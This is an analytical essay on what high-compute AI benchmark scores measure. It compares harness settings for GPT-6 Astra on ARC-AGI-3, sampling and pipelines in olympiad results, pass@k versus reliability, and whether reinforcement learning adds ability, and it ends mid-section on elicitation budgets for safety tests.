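ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings in each harness:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
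| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline scores come from different settings, 62.7% from max and 99.9% from high. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at max and 45.1 at high. Under ARC Prize's policy, each score comes from a single run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be due to chance.

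The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement, sent to journalists under embargo, gave a score of 98.6%. That matches the max setting, and the published post used the higher number. The article also quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Choosing the best of the six settings made little difference here, since the worst still scored 96.7% in the second harness.

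All 12 runs cost well over ARC Prize's $10,000 cap, and its policy has no exception that covers them. Astra also cost more per game than human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,800, which is more than $139 per game because the semi-private set contains only some of the 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What the second harness adds

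The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, and the model selects which notes to keep for later turns. Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand. In one game, it recorded a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, and then shorten the first to 1.

The Provider Adapter harness manages the model's memory with two features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue.

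OpenAI had argued for both features in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving Sol with only its past moves and some brief notes. For example, a model might work out on its fifth move that a switch rotates a wall, and plan to press the switch three times. On the sixth move it would see that it had pressed the switch, but unless it had written down why, it would have to work that out again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol eventually couldn't see its early moves either.

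When OpenAI turned on both features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster, across the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses.

Both harnesses use the same weights, games, permitted actions and scoring. ARC Prize doesn't mention extra samples, a verifier or hints about the games in its description of the second harness. The second harness uses less computation because the model no longer has to work out the same things again.

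One result is harder to explain this way. With reasoning set to "none", the second harness raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for most of the gain at that setting, or "none" may still allow some reasoning. ARC Prize tested the two features only together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

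### A clearer comparison than o3

OpenAI changed the weights, the training and the computation between o3-preview, which scored 87.5%, and the released o3, which scored 60.8%, so nobody can tell how much of the drop each change caused. Astra's two runs at the max setting differed only in the harness, so the 35.9-point gap between their scores is, apart from chance, the effect of OpenAI's two features.

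Adding OpenAI's results for Sol gives a rough version of the four-way comparison that is missing for o3:

| | ARC Prize's harness | With both OpenAI features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Replacing Sol with Astra adds 49.4 points in ARC Prize's harness and 60.3 with the features on. The features add 25.0 points for Sol and 35.9 for Astra. Changing the model therefore adds more than turning on the features, whichever is done first. These figures are approximate, because the two models played different games and OpenAI itself ran the second test of Sol. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, which would exaggerate Astra's advantage, but Sol did worse on the semi-private games.

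Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effects of the model and the harness. The Next Web made this comparison in its launch coverage and later pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.

### Whether Astra "saturates" the benchmark

In its launch post, OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it scores so close to the maximum that the test can hardly measure further progress. OpenAI also quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He was referring to Astra's result with the Provider Adapter harness, where it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

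ARC Prize gave the 63% score more prominence in its own announcement. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post, which lists 63% first and then 99% "via a new provider adapter harness". ARC Prize says that the Standard harness gives the "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

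It makes sense to be strict about harnesses because a person who knows a game can build much of the solution into the harness, and the score then partly measures that person's work. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize made the same point by adding a "Human Intelligence Harness", built with as much human knowledge as possible, to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for custom systems. That harness scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026.

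OpenAI replies that a shared interface can still put some models at a disadvantage. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, so a harness that discards that reasoning removes something they rely on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models, one without features that Anthropic's already offered. Human players also remember why they made their last move, so in that respect the Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions of the human test.

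François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted OpenAI's argument in July. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general-purpose settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two features meet these conditions, but the Human Intelligence Harness doesn't.

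"Saturates" is therefore a fair description of Astra's results with OpenAI's memory features, where the lowest of the six scores is 3.3 points below the maximum. In the Standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the benchmark can still measure how well Astra plays when it must rely on its own notes. The claim would have been clearer if OpenAI had named the harness.

Neither score settles whether Astra is artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a saturated score would not prove this, and it repeated in September that it was not claiming this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, found the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

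### Whether the features belong to the released model

The Next Web says that "an assembled system" scored 99.9%, while "the thing on sale is a model". But it also acknowledges that the Provider Adapter harness uses two documented features that any developer can call. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the Provider Adapter harness is closer than the Standard harness to the product most users have.

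The 99.9% score belongs to the released model if that means the model with settings the public can use. Developers have to turn the features on, though, so OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface over the older Chat Completions one. A developer who discards the reasoning between requests may get results closer to 62.7%. The public also had to wait briefly, since OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days.

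A different score from the same launch fails this test. OpenAI's post at one point listed Sol's score on ExploitBench, another benchmark, as 11.5%, after an earlier version of the post had listed 5.5%. According to The Next Web, the higher figure reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol.

Custom harnesses are a harder case, because customers could often build them too. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test but cleared every level in a harness that NVIDIA built.

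A customer with enough skill could probably do what NVIDIA did, but access to Claude doesn't include the harness. Availability alone is therefore too loose a test of what counts as part of the released model. A feature counts if the company supplies it for general use and the customer only has to switch it on. If someone has to design a program for a particular kind of task, the score belongs to the model and that program together.

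### Land's system and Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2

Two results on ARC-AGI-2 from February 2026 show how much this boundary depends on who writes the program. Johan Land's system, built on existing models, scored 72.9%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, so the gap amounts to about 14 puzzles. At least two human testers had solved each puzzle in the set.

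Outside developers often build such systems around a refinement loop. According to ARC Prize, the program prompts a model for many candidate solutions to a puzzle, checks them to get feedback, and repeats this until it has a good answer. The developer J. Berman used such a loop to improve solution rules written in plain language. Noemon's entry runs Gemini 3.1 Pro through a cycle of reasoning, validation and refinement, and a judge chooses among the candidates.

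Deep Think's parallel thinking also goes beyond a single chain of thought, but Google built it into the product and runs it on its own servers. A subscriber only has to ask a question, while a user of Land's system has to run the program and pay for the models it calls.

ARC Prize's rules treat the two approaches differently. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize gives a model the puzzle and collects the answer, with no outside program or tools. Deep Think can meet that condition no matter how many lines of reasoning Google runs before the model replies. If an outside developer organised the same work in a separate program, it would count as a custom system. To qualify for verification, a custom system must be open source, finish within 12 hours and stay within the $10,000 cap, which is about $83 for each of the 120 puzzles.

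Google's and Land's procedures ran on different models, so the gap between 72.9% and 84.6% doesn't measure the difference between the procedures alone. Running Land's program on the model inside Deep Think would help separate the two effects, but only Google could do that. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects ideas from outside systems to become part of later models, and gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example of a technique that developers first applied from outside the model.

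### Results and rules since October

ARC Prize kept both harnesses. Under its testing policy as of late November 2026, it uses them to answer different questions and reports their results separately, with a clear label on each. ARC Prize doesn't appear to have rerun Astra or revised the model's scores.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But the table has only one column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness. If these scores come from the Standard harness, they beat Astra's 62.7% by at least 35 percentage points after little more than two months. If they come from Provider Adapter runs, they are about level with Astra's earlier result, and each model used its own company's memory features.

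The same column lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, the comparison that The Next Web had corrected in September.

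## What a high-compute score is a score of

The seven cases differ in more than the amount of computation. Some used new weights, some drew more samples, and some put a program around a model that anyone could already use.

| Case | Public access to the weights | Extra training before the test | What multiplied the computation | What selected the answer | What users could get at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
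| o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 | None | 300 ARC training tasks | 1,024 samples per task | Not disclosed | o1, which scored 35% |
| Released o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | Through OpenAI's products | None directly on ARC data, according to OpenAI | A higher reasoning setting | No separate selection known | The tested model and setting |
| OpenAI's model at the 2025 IMO | None | Reinforcement learning for hard-to-check tasks, some mathematical data | Hours of reasoning, unknown parallel computation | Not disclosed | Public models, the best of which scored 13 points |
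| Deep Think (IMO Gold) | A small group of mathematicians and academics | Reinforcement learning, a corpus of solutions | Hours of parallel thinking | Deep Think, by an undisclosed method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a bronze-level Deep Think from 1 August |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's pipeline | Through Google's products | None for the test | Many drafts, checks and corrections | The same model, in five checks | The same model and the published code |
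| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Free download | Training to write and check proofs | Up to 16 rounds of new proofs, 64 checks per proof | The same model, by average score | The weights and code, for anyone with the hardware |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Through OpenAI's products, within days | Not disclosed | Nothing (the higher score took less computation) | No separate selection reported | The same model, with memory features that developers can switch on |

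### What each reading requires

A score describes the released model only if the public could use the same weights with the same settings. It describes a separate system if the test procedure does work that the weights alone do not. A score shows what the weights can achieve only if they stayed fixed during the test and the procedure supplied no part of the answer. One score can meet several of these conditions.

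*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, points out that the core of a language model only turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. Another program has to convert those scores into probabilities, pick a token and repeat. Weights therefore never solve a problem alone, so the condition needs a baseline for what counts as "alone". The most useful one here is a single chain of thought written in reply to the problem.

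| Score | Describes the released model? | Describes a separate system? | Shows what the weights can reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 87.5% | No | Yes | Yes, if a vote chose the grids |
| Released o3, 60.8% | Yes | Not as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Yes, as a minimum |
| OpenAI's IMO model, 35 points | No | Probably | Probably, depending on the selection rule |
| Deep Think (IMO Gold), 35 points | No | Yes | Yes, for that version's weights and with general hints |
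| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pipeline, five problems | No | Yes | Yes, on the three problems without hints |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 35 points | Yes, for users who copy the paper's settings | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | Yes, a few days later | Only in a weak sense | Yes |

DeepSeekMath-V2 meets all three conditions because DeepSeek released the search along with the weights, and the same weights write, check and rank the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was just as easy for the public to use, but two outside researchers built the search that reached gold level. A Google customer who sent a single request got far fewer than five solved problems.

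OpenAI has kept private some of the facts needed to determine what the scores of both versions of o3 and of its Olympiad model measure. If a second model with its own weights picked o3-preview's grids, the 87.5% score is partly due to that second model. OpenAI's programming-contest result also can't be credited to GPT-5 alone, because an unreleased model chose which of GPT-5's programs to submit.

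Astra is a weak example of a separate system because the Provider Adapter harness mostly preserves the model's own reasoning between moves. The 62.7% from the Standard harness is also a score for the released model, with different settings. A released model can therefore have several correct scores on one test, and readers need the settings to know which one applies.

Harding and Sharadin treat a model before and after further training as two models. On that view, the 87.5% is a score for the weights OpenAI had already trained on ARC tasks, and it isn't direct evidence about any earlier version. They add that if a small amount of further training is enough to produce an ability, this is indirect evidence that the earlier model already had it. OpenAI hasn't published how much training it did on the 300 tasks.

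A score is also only a lower bound on what a model's weights can do. The released o3's 60.8% shows that its weights can reach at least that score, but another procedure might get a higher score from the same weights.

### A conditional account of ability

Treating a score as evidence of ability assumes some theory of what ability is, as Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*. Harding and Sharadin offer one that starts from an old idea in philosophy, that a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try.

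Their running example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may make mistakes in a badly lit room without having lost his skill. He might sort every vase correctly because he has seen them before and memorised the labels, in which case his perfect record is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. His results can therefore understate or overstate his ability.

Harding and Sharadin's definition for models handles both problems. They say a model can do a task if there are background conditions under which, across examples of the task, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing the task. Background conditions include the prompt and the sampling method, so they are largely what engineers call the inference configuration.

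Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of "trying", so the definition doesn't require a model to have intentions. The model's output should change when a relevant part of the problem changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 by adding, it should give a different answer for 24 + 34 and the same answer when the question says "plus" instead of "+". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question is will fail the first check, although its original answer was correct.

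On this account, the higher of Astra's two scores is better evidence of its ability. A harness that discards the model's reasoning after each move is rather like the badly lit room. Harding and Sharadin also argue that a fair comparison of abilities should give each model the conditions in which it does best, as long as it is still trying to do the task. ARC Prize's common harness is useful for a different purpose, finding out how models perform without special arrangements.

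The test of trying is harder to apply to ARC puzzles. Replacing the digits in a grid with other symbols leaves the rule unchanged, so a model that is working out the rule should still find it. GPT-5.2 did worse when Beger and colleagues made that change, but if the new symbols were merely harder to read, the drop doesn't show that it can't work out the rule. The test gives a clear result only when we already know which changes make a problem harder to read.

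### What counts as trying when a system draws 1,024 samples

Harding and Sharadin's definition depends on whether a model succeeds when it tries. For each puzzle, o3-preview wrote 1,024 samples, and either a single sample or the whole run could count as a try.

If each sample is an attempt, the relevant figure is how often a typical sample succeeds, which ARC Prize didn't publish for o3-preview. A model that solves a puzzle in 10% of its samples wouldn't normally count as able to solve it. If the whole run is one attempt, o3-preview succeeded on 87.5% of the tasks, which is fairly reliable.

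The definition permits the second way of counting because it treats the sampling method as a background condition. On this view, drawing 1,024 samples and taking a vote brings out an ability that the weights already have. But Harding and Sharadin think that when a program chains model calls together in complex ways, it is more appropriate to call the result a new model. They describe the boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest treating something as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. DeepSeekMath-V2's weights ran both with and without the large search, so by this rule the search isn't part of the model.

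The behavioural test also needs adjusting for random sampling, because a changed output may be due to chance rather than the changed question. A tester would have to compare how often each answer appears before and after the change, or compare the answers that win the vote. The wording of proofs nearly always varies, so the tester would have to check whether each one still argues for the right statement.

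Another difficulty is deciding which outputs to leave out. Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards outputs that aren't attempts, such as refusals, and measures reliability on the rest. OpenAI's "No answer" on problem 6 came after hours of work, so it is better classed as a failed attempt than as a refusal. If we discarded it, the model would have a perfect record at the Olympiad.

The same mistake is possible with o3's partial run at its high setting. A dropped connection is not evidence that o3 lacked an ability, but leaving out the missing tasks made the model look better than it was, because most of them were harder. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a whole domain when a model has attempted only a narrow range of examples. Their warning also applies to any system that submits only the answers it is confident about.

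### The triviality objection

Given enough samples, almost any model may produce a correct solution to a problem, so one correct solution among many samples is a poor reason to say that a set of weights "can" solve it.

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 1,000-token proof is 1 in 10^5,000. Even if there were 10^1,000 acceptable ways to write the proof, the chance would be only 1 in 10^4,000. But any proof short enough for UNIFORM to write has some chance of appearing, so pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. In that sense UNIFORM "can" prove every theorem with a short enough proof, so we learn nothing about a real model from being told that it can too.

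Real models don't have this property in every setting. Many testers use a sampling method that removes the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some texts impossible. But that restriction comes from the sampling configuration. The weights normally give every token some probability, so the objection still applies to them.

Guessing is also a practical problem on tests with short answers. A program that picks AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possible answers has a pass@1,024 of about 64% without doing any mathematics. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. A model without special training on the problems reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples. Random guessing among the 30 values would succeed about 97% of the time with just 100 guesses.

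Proofs and ARC grids are much harder to guess. A 10-by-10 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways, so blind guessing won't find the right one. A thousand samples from o3-preview aren't comparable to a thousand random grids. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the high-compute scores, but it shows that "some procedure" is too broad. There are three natural ways to narrow it.

A test could require the system to submit one answer, or the number the rules allow, without seeing the answer key. This would remove most of the credit for lucky guesses. If a system guesses at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers, a majority vote over 1,024 guesses is right about 0.1% of the time, even though at least one of those guesses is right 64% of the time (its pass@1,024).

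This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Lean's proof checker works without a list of answers. If UNIFORM wrote random Lean code for long enough, the checker would accept a proof of any theorem that has one. The combined system would submit only correct proofs, even though the part that writes them has almost no mathematical skill.

The condition also excludes human help that doesn't give the answer, such as Huang and Yang's hint on problem 2, which came from people who knew which technique would work.

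**A bounded budget.** Any realistic limit on the number of attempts excludes UNIFORM. A computer that had written a billion billion proofs per second since the Big Bang would have written fewer than 10^36 by now, far short of 10^4,000. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar reply in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They concede that random tokens would produce correct reasoning given an astronomically large number of samples, but the models they tested produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 samples.

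Choosing the limit is harder. The amount of compute that ARC Prize's $10,000 cap buys changes with prices, and the Olympiad's 4.5-hour sessions don't limit parallel computation. A limit on samples or tokens is more stable. But even a strict limit can be generous on an easy test, as the 64% score for random AIME guesses shows. It would also help to give a blind search the same budget and selection rule, and to credit the model only with what it achieves beyond that search. This comparison would matter on ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize estimated that a brute-force program search could solve at least half the tasks.

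A single success among many problems may be luck, even with a fair selection rule and a modest budget. Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring reliability with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's samples are correct. They compare an imaginary model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others.

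| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

Model A looks far better if we count any success in ten samples, and far worse if we require success in 80% of samples. Dragoi and colleagues show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

As k grows, the weights shift towards very low values of τ. At k = 1,024, over 99% of the weight is on values below 0.5%. A pass@1,024 score therefore measures almost entirely whether a model ever succeeds, rather than how reliably it does.

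Requiring every high-compute system to have reliable samples would be too strict, since a good selection rule is meant to get a reliable result from unreliable samples. It makes more sense to require that the submitted answers be reliable. Checking this would mean repeating the whole run several times, which is expensive when a run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Olympiad results give especially little evidence of reliability, because OpenAI and Google each reported one result on the exam. A system that solved each of the first five problems in only 70% of complete runs would still solve all five in about one run in six.

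A result that meets all three conditions supports the useful claim that these weights reliably solve problems of a stated kind, using a stated procedure that contains no answers and staying within a stated budget. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to supporting this claim, because its procedure is public and DeepSeek tested the model on several sets of problems. Huang and Yang's pipeline meets the first two conditions on the three Olympiad problems without hints, but its score of 24.8% on advanced IMO-Bench problems is strong evidence that the ability didn't extend to hard problems in general.

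### One instance, a set of samples or a pipeline

A claim tightened in this way mentions both weights and a procedure, which raises the question of which has the ability. Harding and Sharadin attribute it to the weights and treat sampling as a condition. A customer may care more about a single instance, meaning one run of the weights on one request. For a complicated search, the ability is often best attributed to the whole pipeline.

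Independent samples joined by a vote are the easier case. The vote can be right even when most samples are wrong, and the program that counts the votes does no mathematics. If we knew how often one instance gives each possible answer, we could predict the result of the vote without running it. The voted score therefore reflects a property of the weights that repeated sampling reveals, although a single instance is less reliable than the set.

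This changes when instances read each other's work. Suppose a proof needs two separate ideas, and each sample has a 1% chance of finding either one. The chance that one sample finds both is 0.01%, so 1,024 independent samples will produce the proof about 10% of the time. But each idea will almost certainly appear in at least one sample. If later instances can read the earlier samples, recognise the useful ideas and combine them, the system will nearly always find the proof. Success then depends on what the program passes on to later instances, so the success rate of a single isolated request is no longer enough to predict it.

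Several systems in the table work this way, including DeepSeek's search, Huang and Yang's pipeline, and Deep Think. OpenAI's Olympiad system may have done so too. The clearest evidence that sharing matters comes from Dang and colleagues, whose pipeline scored much lower when they kept the same weights but removed the extracted statements. But instances that read the same flawed draft may all adopt its error.

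Passing text between calls, which a vote doesn't do, isn't enough by itself to credit an ability to the pipeline rather than the weights. One long chain of thought also builds on its own earlier text, and a second call that continues a first draft does much the same work as one call with twice the token limit. Likewise, Astra may play the end of a game from a summary of the beginning, and most people would still say that one player finished it. The case for crediting the pipeline is stronger when the program gives different calls different jobs and controls which calls see which drafts and when the search stops.

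Removing a system's outside support is one proposed way to tell real ability from dependence on that support. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) compares two imaginary systems that both score 80% on retrieving facts. One keeps the facts in its working text and falls to 20% when it loses access to that text. The other does better with a search tool but still works fairly well without it. The paper calls the first case contortion, because the support inflates the score, and the second compensation, because the support extends an ability the system already has.

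By this test, Dang and colleagues' pipeline looks like contortion, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62 points lower without it. Yet the pipeline contained no mathematics that Claude hadn't written. The size of a drop measures how much a system depends on its support, and finding out whether that support contributed any of the answer takes a separate check. The dependence is what matters to a customer who has only the model, but a claim about the weights depends more on where the answer came from.

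### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In four of the seven cases, the model is known to have had extra training for the kind of problem in the test. That training may have given the models new abilities, or it may have made them much more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Researchers have argued over this since 2025, mostly about reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, and much of their evidence comes from pass@k results.

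Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original models, called base models, overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 samples. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

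A made-up test with two problems shows how both can happen. Before training, the model solves one problem in 10% of samples and the other in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 60% and never solves the second.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| pass@1,024 | almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful for a single request but covers fewer problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made sampling more efficient and didn't create new reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check used only two problems. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's didn't restore its coverage.

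They found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised the whole pass@k curve. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 partly by distillation.

Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, given how well random numbers do on the AIME. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

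Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think guessing matters more than this. They count a sample as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right, and they use another language model to judge the reasoning. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model outscored its base model at every number of samples tested, up to 1,024. They also cite a different trained model whose ordinary pass@k improved, including on recent programming problems.

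Wen and colleagues explain mathematically why rewarding correct answers also improves reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's reasoning chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while faulty ones do so 20% of the time. Then 27% of samples earn the reward, and two-thirds of those contain faulty reasoning. But a sound chain still earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for a faulty one and 0.27 overall, so training that favours above-average samples makes sound chains more common. This is a good argument that the training improves reasoning as well as answers. However, it assumes the model already produces some sound chains, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the training makes existing solutions more frequent.

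Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They created programming puzzles in a new language based on an old factory-building game, so that a model could hardly have seen the solutions before. On one family of puzzles, a small Qwen model solved none with 128 samples per puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because it learns from differences between good and bad samples and every sample had failed.

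Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for each test case a program passed, but it still produced almost no complete solutions. Next they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly. The final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability in any practical sense, but it doesn't prove that the starting model had no chance of solving the puzzles. If the test drew 128 samples for each of 100 puzzles, 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%. If every puzzle had that success rate, 10,000 samples per puzzle would solve about 86% of them. The partial rewards also gave the model information about which steps were useful, which the usual right-or-wrong reward doesn't provide. Sun and colleagues say that on easier problems,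 or with weaker training methods, reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing skills.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that make a trained model better. Training had raised a small Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This mixture scored 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%.

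With 256 samples per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%. Using a few of the trained model's choices therefore kept most of the gain in accuracy while losing less variety. This supports the view that the base model already had most of what it needed to write a solution.

The 4% still amounts to about 250 tokens in an average solution, and the score depended on the trained model choosing them. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, with the same opening word, the score was only 14.7%. They also tried a sampling method that exaggerates the base model's preferences without training. It helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME, at least with the settings and length limit they used. Training had taught the model something about which step to take at critical points, even if the base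 model could carry out the steps that followed.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training can both narrow and widen the range of problems a model can solve, in two stages, as probability shifts between possible solutions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Training makes success more frequent on tasks the model sometimes solves, and may produce new abilities on tasks near the edge of what it can do.

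Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as an "ability". If one success in 1,024 samples is enough, a model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 samples to solving it in half of them has gained almost no new ability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, which requires reliability, the same model may have gained the ability during training. A customer would notice this gain, because they could get a solution in a request or two instead of needing a thousand samples and a good selection rule.

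None of this research tested the gold-medal models. OpenAI and Google haven't published pass@k curves for those models before and after their extra training, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier weights could have produced the same proofs with a larger search. Because DeepSeek's release is open, anyone with the hardware could do a partial check by drawing many proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2 and from the DeepSeek model it came from, then having experts grade both sets.

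## Which configuration a safety test should use

Developers and governments test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If they test a model only at product settings, they may miss what a well-funded user could get the same model to do with longer runs, more attempts or a better program. For example, a pipeline raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on advanced Olympiad proofs by 62 points. A gap that large in a test of dangerous capabilities could move a model from below a safety threshold to above it.

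In testing, elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance. It includes writing good prompts, setting the inference budget (the tokens, time or money a run may use) and building scaffolding (the tools and programs around the model).

### What the safety frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company expects to need for models that could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version, quoted in ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound. This principle doesn't set the number of tokens, attempts or dollars a test should use. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

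Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, has sections on the content and external review of the company's Risk Reports, but none of its section headings mentions elicitation or inference budgets. An outside reviewer can judge a low score in a Risk Report only if Anthropic discloses the inference budget used to obtain it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it recognise that assessing a general-purpose model's risks should include other software that people may combine with the model and "the computing resources available at inference", but only as far as these are "reasonably foreseeable". The code sets no figure, so companies have to decide which budgets are foreseeable. It is easy to foresee a government paying several hundred thousand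 dollars for a run like o3-preview's, but much harder to foresee a lone criminal doing so.

### A cyber score at two budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much the budget matters for cyber skills. In its suite of short tasks, a model must obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag, which a program can check.

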